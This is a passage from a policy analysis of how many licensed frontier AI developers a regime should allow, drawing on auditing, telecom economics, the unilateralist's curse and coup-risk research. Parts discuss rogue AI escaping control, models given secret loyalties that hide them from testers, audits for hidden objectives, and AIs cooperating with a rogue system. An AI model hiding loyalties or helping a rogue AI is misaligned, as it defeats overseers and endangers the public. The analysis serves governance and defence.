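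Revocation is the only loss that a regulator chooses, and the threat of it gives licensees a reason to obey the other rules. The threat is credible only to the extent that the regulator is willing to lose the licensee. If N licensees are equal in size and one leaves, each of the others must grow by 1/(N − 1) to replace it. That is a quarter with five licensees and half with three. With two, the remaining licensee must double in size and becomes a monopoly. With one, there is no other licensee to replace it, so it can break the rules knowing that the regulator may not dare to shut it down.

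Something like this happened in accounting. Arthur Andersen was one of five firms that audited most large companies. In June 2002, an American jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients had been leaving since prosecutors brought the charge in March, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

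That left four large audit firms, and regulators worried about losing another. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. It paid $456 million, and prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charge and drop it if the firm met their terms, instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed it. They wanted to avoid being left with three firms, but also to spare innocent employees. Still, the case suggests that even four licensees may be too few for a regulator to revoke a licence without hesitation. If so, three would provide most of the redundancy in the table but would be too few for the threat of revocation to discipline them.

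Large companies cannot always choose among all four major audit firms, because independence rules bar a firm from auditing a company that buys certain other services from it. AI customers face no such rule, and many already buy from more than one developer. But governments may be more reluctant to lose an AI licensee than an audit firm. A state whose only licensee builds its military systems will resist revocation of that license even if there are nine other licensees elsewhere.

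Smaller penalties are easier to impose. In 2023, over its audits of the collapsed payments company Wirecard, EY was banned by Germany's audit regulator from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years, but it could keep existing ones. An AI regulator could similarly stop a licensee from training new models while its old ones stayed in service. Smith's separate licences for training and release would make this simple. Such a ban could work even with a single licensee, as long as the fault was not in the models customers were already using.

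### What the survivors are for

How many licensees need to survive depends on what the world needs them to do. Hospitals and banks that rely on AI need uninterrupted service, but that does not necessarily require a second frontier developer. An administrator could keep a bankrupt licensee's models running, or customers could switch to a slightly older model from another provider. A second licensee with spare computing power would ease the transition, but so would requiring each licensee to deposit a copy of its models with a trusted custodian.

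Surviving licensees could also act as a check on a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped its developer's control. This requires another AI of about the same ability, and the licensee that produced the rogue cannot be relied on to provide it, so only the other N − 1 count. With the table's figures, the chance that none of them is available is 20 percent with two licensees, 6.6 percent with three and 4.4 percent with four. Checking a rogue AI therefore justifies about one more licensee than the table suggests.

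Shared flaws would weaken the check further. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overrates the less accurate ones, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. For the same reason, one licensee's AI could miss a fault in another's. It might also help a rogue AI, since Bengio argues that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to cooperate.

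A third purpose is defence against people who misuse AI, including thieves and secret projects. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that many AIs are safer than a few under tight control, partly because defending critical infrastructure requires broad access. But access depends on how many organisations may use a model, and a single licensee could supply every hospital and power company. The case for several developers is that a weakness in the only model would be a weakness in everyone's defences.

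### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, combined the last two purposes by proposing a network of research laboratories. The laboratories would study how to build safe AI that can defend humanity against rogue AI, in case regulation fails to prevent it. Regulation might fail because some countries have weak rules, companies and armies cut corners, or criminals ignore the law. Bengio argued that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves would need help that was also smarter than they are.

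The laboratories would be non-profits, independent of any one government but mostly publicly funded. A group of democracies would set them up under a multilateral organisation that would coordinate their work, set safety standards and possibly pool their computing power. The rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share progress with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders, so that criminals or a rogue AI could not prepare for those methods.

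Bengio's claim that the network would have no single point of failure depends on the laboratories sharing their discoveries. If one laboratory's AI went rogue, it would face several good AIs "of at least equal capability". If that laboratory had kept its discoveries to itself, its rogue AI might be far more capable than any other. Likewise, if one of the democracies fell, the others would have comparable AI to keep a balance. Bengio also expected several laboratories pursuing different approaches to make faster progress than one.

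But sharing can pass on flaws as well as discoveries. Laboratories that adopt one another's training methods become more equal in ability, but one fault is then more likely to corrupt them all. In the earlier sum, sharing makes each survivor more useful but increases the part of q that adding licensees cannot remove. The network could reduce this trade-off by sharing test results and warnings freely while requiring its members to train their models differently.

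Bengio gave no number of laboratories, but wanted the work spread across more than "just one or a handful of countries", which suggests a larger N than redundancy alone would justify. He wanted the laboratories to be non-profits because a company has reason to hide a discovery from rivals, which would restore the single point of failure. A treaty that licensed five competing companies would therefore lack the sharing on which the argument depends. The essay also warned that licensing requirements could give excessive power to those who controlled a few permitted laboratories.

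Bengio repeated the idea in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), which proposed non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral governance. It compared them to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which was created by an international convention and is subject to the rules of its host countries. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bengio and many co-authors made a different proposal, that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They put the American share of AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, and wanted other countries to stop depending on the United States and China.

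The blueprint would add one frontier developer, or perhaps a few. Its partners would pool chips, data and some early stages of training, so it offers less redundancy than a network of independent laboratories. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that enough countries would contribute without coming into conflict over who controls the technology. Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, also think the leaders are too far ahead for the others to catch up. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026) reported these objections, along with Bengio's answer that countries should at least try and would gain practice in governing AI together.

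In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked states to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, with compulsory liability insurance and incident reports. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy. He did not say in the speech how many developers should receive licences. The following month, he joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

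### Stealing a model

When licensed developers share their discoveries, a thief has several places to steal them from. Theft differs from other losses because it adds an unlicensed developer, which may be less careful than any licensee.

If each licensee independently has a 10 percent chance of losing a model to thieves, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two licensees, 27 percent with three and 41 percent with five. For five licensees to have the same combined risk as a single project, each would have to cut its own risk to about 2 percent. These figures are also invented, and they assume that thieves would try no harder to rob a single project than to rob each of several.

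Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes that assumption. A single project might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready, because it would hold everything a thief wanted. If this doubled its risk to 20 percent, it would be no safer than two licensees at 10 percent each, though still much safer than five. The number of security systems grows with the number of projects, but the number of staff and buildings to protect depends more on total size, so a very large project could have more weak points than several small ones.

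The remaining dispute is whether a government could protect two to five projects as well as one. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks it might. The American government could provide security for all of them or require them to meet a high standard, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply. Better security technology might also reduce the cost. The opposing argument is that a government has few top experts and would have to spread them across the projects, while a thief could target the weakest project. With more projects, more people could also know the secrets and leak them.

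History does not settle the dispute. The United States ran the Manhattan Project as a single project under military guard, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The weak security that Belfield reported at AI companies in 2024 is little evidence of how secure they could be with a government's help. Forethought concludes that models would be harder to steal from a single project but that thieves would try harder, and it does not know which effect is larger. It thinks a single project is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

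Securing developers would be harder under an international regime than in the case Forethought considers. A licensee in China would be very unlikely to let American intelligence officers design its security, so the parties would need a common standard that each government enforced at home. If every licensee bought the same security system, one undiscovered weakness could expose them all.

### When each licensee decides for itself

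A larger group can also be more dangerous because of honest mistakes in judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some error. If any of them may act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group.

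Suppose that five licensees each have to decide whether to let AI run its own research without human approval. The true value of doing so is V, which is negative if the step is a mistake. Each licensee's estimate is V plus a random error, and F is the probability that an error falls below a given size. One licensee wrongly sees a benefit with probability 1 − F(−V), so the chance that at least one does is

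1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a mistake rises from 16 percent with one licensee to about 50 percent with four. The second column of the table gives this chance, and the third gives the chance if the licensees vote and follow the majority.

| Licensees | Any one may go ahead | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
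| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |

Adding licensees makes the group less reliable if each acts alone, but more reliable if they decide together. Both effects are smaller if the licensees share blind spots.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies besides voting. The licensees could share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. Each could also demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one example, where the true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues against treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents, however they reason. But a company that expects to profit from a release has little reason to adopt a stricter threshold, and it may not know how many rivals have already decided against the same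 step.

Another objection is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends such action in general. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that more of it was useful. Their argument against unilateral action is strongest for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model.

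A veto creates the opposite problem. If any of five licensees could block a change that was truly worth +1, at least one would wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A treaty that required every licensee's consent to tighten a safety rule would therefore work worse as N grew. Majority voting avoids both problems in theory, but licensees voting on a rival's release have a commercial reason to refuse. A regulator that saw all the licensees' evidence and decided alone would have less reason to do so, and adding licensees would no longer make a reckless decision more likely.

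## How the number of licensees distributes power

Even without an accident, licensees could misuse the power their systems give them, and so could the governments that host them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company today earns even 1 percent of world GDP. That could change if one company had sole use of millions of AI workers, each more capable than a human expert. People who worry about such concentration usually want several frontier developers, but one of the most detailed plans for preventing it proposes a single project and relies on several governments to restrain that project.

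### From few developers to concentrated power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a small group could seize a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to help, but AI could replace them. A head of state could staff an army with AI systems that openly obey one person. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that the system serves that person and hides this from testers. Or a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher with one frontier project than with several, but still serious with several, because a chief executive or senior official could exploit a position inside any of them.

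A sole developer could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its AI systems. Finding one takes people who know how to train frontier systems, and probably AI tools about as good as the system being examined. If one developer is far ahead, nobody outside it has either. The developer's own audit is unreliable because the AI systems doing the audit may share the loyalty. With several developers of similar ability, an army could use one company's systems to monitor another's.

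But skilled rivals also need access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams that could see the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. No company will want to show its training data to a competitor, so a licence would have to give inspectors that access. Several licensees would still help, because the inspectors could hire former staff of one to examine another.

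Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems. In Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a single project to give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because it would lose no customers by holding back. Outsiders would then be less able to resist it. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) adds that customers with good AI of their own can bargain, and might demand strong evidence that a system is not secretly loyal to its developer. If one developer behaves badly, the others and their customers can punish it, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this kind of social pressure keeps powerful organisations decent. The essay is deliberately one-sided, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that three developers could collude and act as one.

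The pressure to sell has limits even among close competitors. Anthropic had strong commercial rivals when it decided to give Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones, to defenders of critical systems before releasing it more widely. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* calls this a useful precedent, but one that lets a few private actors decide who can prepare for threats as serious as those from a hostile state.

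A rule could partly substitute for competition. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) proposes requiring companies to sell anyone the models they use internally. Without an exception for dangerous abilities, that rule would forbid a staged release like Anthropic's. Davidson and colleagues would instead share such abilities with a limited set of outsiders, such as auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from every major party.

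Power could also become concentrated through a developer's relationship with its own government. Hadshar and Davidson reason that there is only one President, who can work closely with one project but not with many. A sole project would therefore get more of the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

Adding licensees does not always make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Suppose an army buys its AI from several licensees, each with an independent 5 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. The table shows the risk of a coup in two cases.

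| Suppliers | One disloyal supplier is enough | Most suppliers must be disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and the second case also assumes that disloyal suppliers would work together. But the comparison suggests that an army gains from having more suppliers only if no single supplier's weapons could overpower the rest. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing military production for this reason. They add that buying from several arms makers is not enough if they all use the same AI project's systems, since that project could subvert every weapon.

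### When one licensee pulls ahead

Licensees that start out equal may not stay equal. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a gap of a few months could mean a large difference in ability. Davidson and colleagues report an estimated 40 percent chance that the first four months after AI research is fully automated will bring as much progress as three years did before. A company four months behind might then be as badly outclassed as GPT-2 was by ChatGPT, which could leave only one licensee with significant power.

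A regime could try to keep licensees' capabilities similar. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as capable as its best, or to sell other developers complete copies of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Cotra sees a conflict with safety, because developers in a close race have less time to make their systems safe. A common rule on how fast licensees may advance would largely remove that conflict, since they could stay close without racing.

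The number of developers may also fall without anyone deciding that it should. Davidson and colleagues expect it to, because the cost of frontier development was rising about 2.5-fold a year when they wrote, and because governments may merge projects for security. They acknowledge, however, that in one dataset the most expensive models came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty afterwards. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that costs alone would leave only one developer. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and each cover its costs.

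### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson consider the narrower question of whether the West should develop AGI in one project or several, assuming that China will have its own. One project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Separate companies also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

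A single project could either reduce or intensify racing with China. It could pool Western chips and get further ahead, and a country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if its purpose was to beat China, American politicians would find it harder to justify a pause, however long the lead.

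Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of centralising development in one project is very unclear. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree. A government could write rules for the project, such as forbidding it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. But they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful enough. They also think the benefits of centralising are small, because they expect regulation to control much of the racing between Western companies and expect several projects to be able to protect their models well enough.

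They list several things that would change their minds:

- only a single project could protect its models from thieves;
- governments proved unable to regulate racing between Western companies;
- China could not speed up much in response, perhaps for lack of chips;
- someone designed a reliable way for a single project to sell advanced AI and guard against coups;
- the danger of AI seizing control, or of terrible weapons spreading, turned out to outweigh the danger of dictatorship;
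- a very good single project became politically possible, or the achievable versions of several projects were all bad;
- centralisation was going to happen anyway, so that the only choice was how well to do it.

The comparison of dangers is probably the most important of these. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. They have not modelled the trade-off, and someone who put the chance at 50 percent could accept the rest of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

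If a treaty bound China to limits that inspectors could verify, China would be less free to speed up in response to a Western merger. This would weaken that objection to a single project, but not the objection about power. This is one reason the number of projects may matter less than their design. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a well-designed single project and a badly designed one is larger than the difference between one project and several.

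### One project under a coalition

MacAskill accepts that concentrated power is dangerous but would rely on governments instead of competitors to check it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan that MacAskill describes as tentative and almost certainly wrong in its details. The project would have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI. Without competitors close behind, it could pause for a few months at a dangerous stage, ban some uses of AI and protect its models more easily. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

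The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to take part. Non-members that trained no frontier models would receive some of the profits and could buy AI services.

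| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be based on equity, but companies and individuals would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The other members could not pass anything the United States opposed, because together they would hold at most 48 percent. Major decisions, including what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release one in full, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

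The two-thirds rule restrains the United States less than it seems to. If every share carries a vote, the founders together hold 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else's support. If companies buy the whole 23 percent set aside for later members and only voting shares count, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and reaches two-thirds alone. Only the need for five other founders' consent would then restrain it. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two-thirds of the votes but not that consent, so a government that copied the draft could accidentally remove the main check on American power.

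The plan also has physical checks, in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Half the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, if engineers can make this work, so that unlocking a model would require the consent of six founders. However, once the founders have unlocked a model for a data centre to run, the host country might manage to copy it, and shutting down the data centre would not delete the copy.

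Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the plan relies on governments. If AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice. A private company is the least likely to get that far, since its own government could seize it first. But that would create a government project in a hurry and without other countries. A coalition is safer than a single government because if one member becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

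A coalition also has a drawback. If a single country were pulling ahead, others could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for its chips until it shared its models. The note concedes that this is less likely to work against a coalition that is stronger and controls the whole supply chain. MacAskill's project would thus have more internal checks but fewer external ones. MacAskill's main doubts are that the arrangement is so unusual, that it could be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

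The monopoly would not cover all AI. Members could train models with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal, if the project approved and could verify that the model was not being given the ability to automate much AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues, in the summary of a companion note, for restricting only the most dangerous abilities and encouraging useful ones, such as forecasting. That could make one project more acceptable to industry, though according to the note, it is unclear whether this is technically feasible.

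### One company or several, with owners everywhere

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading power through shareholding. Private companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies. Bostrom calls the version with one company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N, and doesn't favor either. Competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers if AGI is much like other technologies, but if AGI carries extraordinary risks, the leading developer may need to be able to stop and test its safeguards without being overtaken.

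Bostrom offers one argument for a very small number of licensees. If a company refuses to make a product because it thinks the product would harm society, a competitor may make it instead, but a company with no competitors could keep it off the market. This matters most where regulators are too slow, because otherwise the state can forbid the product to every company at once. Bostrom expects regulators to fall behind if AI advances very fast. Much would then depend on the judgment of whoever ran the company, and with only one company, customers could not go elsewhere if that judgment was bad.

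To create OGI-1, the United States could make frontier development illegal without a licence and issue only one licence. It could then press other countries to ban competing projects. Bostrom doubts that persuading other countries would be easy, since China might give up its own projects for a joint intergovernmental one but not for an American company.

Bostrom argues that even OGI-1 would share the benefits more widely than an American government project, which would exclude the roughly 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for a national project in which every American has an equal stake and, as a rough estimate, 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both distributions are very unequal.

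Owning shares does not give foreigners much protection if the host government wants control. Under Bostrom's plan, the American government would promise not to nationalise the company, but could still block its products. Existing law lets the government make companies disclose what their technology can do and prioritise government orders. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that data centres keep running only while enough of those countries send regular approval. No single foreign country could then shut the company down, but a group could. The same method could prevent any one founder of MacAskill's project from stopping it.

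### Companies or governments

In these arguments, N can mean the number of companies or the number of host governments. The fear that nobody could expose a developer, or that it would keep its best systems to itself, is a reason to have several companies. The fear that a government would take over the developers is a reason to have several host governments. The hypothetical cases in the table show that a regime with five licensees can still lack one or the other.

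| Who holds the licences | Licensees | Governments involved | Can American customers switch to another American developer? | Can one government command every licensee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One company in each of five countries, including the United States | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| Three American companies and two Chinese | 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| One American company and one Chinese | 2 | 2 | No | No |
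| One project with MacAskill's nine founders | 1 | 9 | No | Only by overriding the other founders |

The five American companies could expose one another's misconduct and compete for customers. They would do little to reassure Beijing, and they might not protect Americans from their own government. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that automation makes a firm easier to seize. A government that takes over a company today needs the company's engineers to keep working, and they can refuse or leave. If AI does most of the work, control of the data centres may be enough. The post also warns that a government that forces its way into AI development may become the centre of power.

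Licensing one company in each of five countries solves that problem but creates another. The American army would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company's AI monitor its weapons, so it would have no acceptable second supplier unless an ally had a licensed company. To avoid both problems, a regime would need at least two companies in each country or group of allies. With two such groups, N would be four. Three companies in each group would give an army two independent checks on a supplier, but would raise N to six.

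Governments can host equal numbers of companies and still have unequal power. The blueprint that Bengio helped write estimates that about three-quarters of computing power is American. If that estimate is right, the effective number of governments is about 1.7, however many companies each one hosts. A treaty that divided licences equally would not change that figure unless it also moved chips between countries.

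*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates three things that a count of developers mixes together: who develops the models, who provides AI services, and who controls how people use them. It finds clear signs of concentration in development and moderately strong ones in services, but argues that control is still spread among many users. That spread partly offsets the concentration in development as long as developers sell their best models. If they keep those models for themselves, users control only the weaker ones that developers release.

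A single project can also divide power internally. Davidson and colleagues suggest having different teams write the rules for a model's behaviour, prepare its training data and train it, so that nobody acting alone could insert a secret loyalty. Rules could also require several people to approve dangerous decisions and the legislature to approve senior appointments. These divisions work only if human staff keep their jobs after AI could replace them, because a chief executive who directs a workforce of obedient AI systems doesn't have to persuade anyone.

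Hadshar and Davidson think internal checks are weaker than competition, because a project can abandon a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Competition has less of this advantage under a licensing regime, because policy also determines the number of competitors. A government that wanted one obedient developer could revoke the other licences. If several governments agreed on a minimum number of licensees that none of them could change alone, this would be harder to do, and competition would be a more dependable check on power.

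### One trainer and many sellers

A regime could also allow only one organisation to train frontier models but many to sell them. In Hadshar and Davidson's version, a central project does only the basic training and safety tests. It must share models close to its best with private companies, which fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and sell access. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the companies hold licences for this work. N would then be one for training, but there might be dozens of licensed sellers.

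This arrangement would prevent racing between frontier developers and could still give customers a choice of sellers, who would compete on price and service. A hospital that disliked one seller could switch to another. The sellers would also have a strong incentive to complain if the project delayed a model or favoured one of them.

Having several companies sell versions of the project's model would do much less to protect against secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues warn that a loyalty in the original model might survive fine-tuning, so an army that bought from five sellers could get the same hidden flaw from all of them. The sellers might not be able to find it, since they would have no experience training a frontier model and might not see the original data. The project would also have a better model than the ones it shared, and if progress was fast, even a short delay could leave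 everyone else far behind.

Cotton-Barratt raises the same design and worries about whoever decides which companies get access. An official who could cut off a seller would have power over the whole industry without owning any of it. Putting the project under several governments would help reduce this risk. MacAskill's draft treaty treats the transfer of commercial rights to private companies as a major decision, which one government should not be able to make alone. But the sellers' access would then depend on an agreement among governments, and a dispute could delay a new model for every seller.

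## What competition among licensees would preserve

When one project trains the models and many companies sell them, the sellers can compete only over their own mark-ups, because they all sell the same models and pay the project's charge for them. Licensees that train their own models also compete on the models' quality and base price, which should bring lower prices, wider access and more innovation. Each extra licensee usually adds less than the one before, but these benefits level off at different numbers of licensees.

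### Prices in theory

In a standard economic model of a few rivals, each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take it all. A seller that produces one more unit earns the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything it sells. With N equal sellers, each makes 1/N of the total, so each bears only 1/N of the damage that extra output does to the price. The more sellers there are, the more they produce. They stop when

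margin = 1/(N × elasticity)

The margin is the share of the price that exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The table uses an elasticity of 2 and a cost of $1.

| Licensees | Margin | Price | Price cut from the last licensee added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2.00 | |
| 2 | 25% | $1.33 | 33% |
| 3 | 17% | $1.20 | 10% |
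| 4 | 12.5% | $1.14 | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | $1.11 | 3% |
| 6 | 8% | $1.09 | 2% |

If the sellers are unequal, the average margin is 1/(effective number × elasticity). With an elasticity of 2, four licensees with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales would have an average margin of 15 percent. If one had 85 percent and the others 5 percent each, the average margin would be about 37 percent, roughly halfway between the margins for two equal licensees (25 percent) and a monopoly (50 percent), even though there are four licensees.

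The result changes if sellers of identical products compete by setting prices. Two sellers are enough to push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, unless they collude. But neither would recover the cost of training its model, so the second would have no reason to enter. AI developers fall somewhere in between. They set prices, but their models are not identical, and they order chips long before they sell anything, which limits how much they can supply.

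### Small towns and mobile networks

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, studied doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns. They had no figures for margins, so they inferred changes in competition from town size. About 500 people could support one druggist. If two druggists need more than 1,000 people, the second has probably reduced the profit on each customer. If three need only 50% more people than two, the third has changed little.

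In one version of Bresnahan and Reiss's estimates, a town needed nearly four times as many people to support two doctors' practices as to support one. A third practice raised the number of people needed per practice by another 10 percent, and a fourth did not raise it. Most of the trades showed a similar pattern, though plumbers seemed to compete no harder with several in town than with one. Bresnahan and Reiss had expected a more gradual change.

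They also telephoned tyre dealers to ask for prices. Tyres cost about 8 percent less in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices did not differ significantly between towns with one dealer and towns with two, or among towns with three, four and five, so most of the fall seems to have come with the third dealer. But tyres were another 20 percent cheaper in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had far more dealers, so prices in the towns had levelled off well above those in a large market.

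The number of sellers also matters less than how similar they are. The fourth car dealer in a town changed competition more than expected. It was typically a second General Motors dealer, and so the first to sell the same cars as another dealer. By the same logic, a third AI licensee may lower the price of coding models much more if it copies the leading coding model than if it specialises in biology.

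Mobile networks are a better comparison for a licensing regime, since they are expensive to build and nobody can run one without a licence to use the radio spectrum. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2018), in *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*, followed prices and investment in 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that a merger reducing four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by 16.3 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 7.9 to 24.7 percent. The margin formula gives a rise that large only if a 1 percent increase in price cuts sales by about 0.85 percent, an elasticity of 0.85. With the elasticity of 2 used in the table, the formula gives a rise of 5 percent.

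Real mergers usually involve smaller operators. The same method predicts price rises of 6.6 percent for an Austrian merger in 2013 and 3.7 percent for a Dutch one in 2007, though a separate study estimated the Dutch rise at 10 to 17 percent. Mobile prices were falling by 2.2 percent a quarter over the period. A merger with a slightly larger effect than the one from four equal operators to three would have undone eight or nine quarters of that decline. If the price of a given level of AI ability halved every year, a 16 percent rise would undo less than three months of decline. However, licensing only a few developers could do more harm than this comparison suggests, because rivalry may be part of the reason prices fall.

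Genakos and colleagues also found a benefit from concentration. They estimated that after a merger from four operators to three, each remaining operator would invest 19.3 percent more. Even with that increase, three operators would invest about a tenth less in total than four did. But the paper's direct estimates of total industry investment suggest that it is higher in concentrated markets, though they are too imprecise to settle the matter. Fewer operators may also get more from the same money because they don't build the same things twice.

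France shows that a fourth licensee can matter a great deal if it behaves differently from the other three. Free entered the mobile market in January 2012 with cheap, no-contract plans. The three established operators launched new brands to match Free's offer but did not cut the prices of their main brands much. Customers who switched to any of the four cheap brands gained most. Genakos and colleagues consider Free's entry more disruptive than that of the third operator, Bouygues, years earlier.

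*Market Structure, Investment, and Technical Efficiencies in Mobile Telecommunications* (Elliott, Houngbonon and colleagues, 2024) simulated the French mobile market with different numbers of equal operators. More operators meant lower prices but slower downloads. One reason is that customers' requests arrive in bursts, and a single large network can handle them with shorter queues than several small ones. Customers as a whole did best with eight operators, but the best number was four when the operators' profits were counted too. Orange, one of the French operators, helped fund the research.

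If a regime fixed the total number of chips, dividing them among more licensees would lower prices through competition, but customers would wait longer because each licensee would have less spare capacity for a sudden rise in demand. Licensees could partly reduce these waits by renting chips to one another, since one with idle machines could sell time on them to one with a queue.

The gains end at different points in these studies. In the small towns they had mostly ended by the third seller, but the fourth mobile operator still cut bills noticeably, and in the French simulation customers gained up to the eighth. It would be hard to argue from any of these studies that two licensees give customers most of the benefits of competition.

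### Access

A licensee might refuse to serve a country, an industry or a critic, even if they are willing to pay, or it might keep its best model for its own use. Forethought expects competition to create pressure to sell. Most of that pressure probably comes from adding a second licensee, because customers refused by the first can then go to the second.

Additional licensees protect customers' access only if they have different reasons for refusing service. If the American government banned exports of AI services to a country, five American licensees would be no more useful there than one. A licensee based in another country would do more for access there than a sixth American one. Licensees in different countries might also refuse the same customers for good reasons, such as a risk that those customers would build weapons, and regulators would not want a rival to serve them.

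In the simulation by Elliott and colleagues, poorer customers preferred more operators than richer ones did, because they cared more about price and less about download speed. But low prices do not guarantee wide use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Several developers were already competing at the time, so one or two more would be unlikely to close the gap.

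### Why a research contest may need only two entrants

Competition also affects how much developers invent. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) analysed theoretical contests in which a sponsor offers a prize for the best invention, and found that for a large class of these contests the best number of entrants is two.

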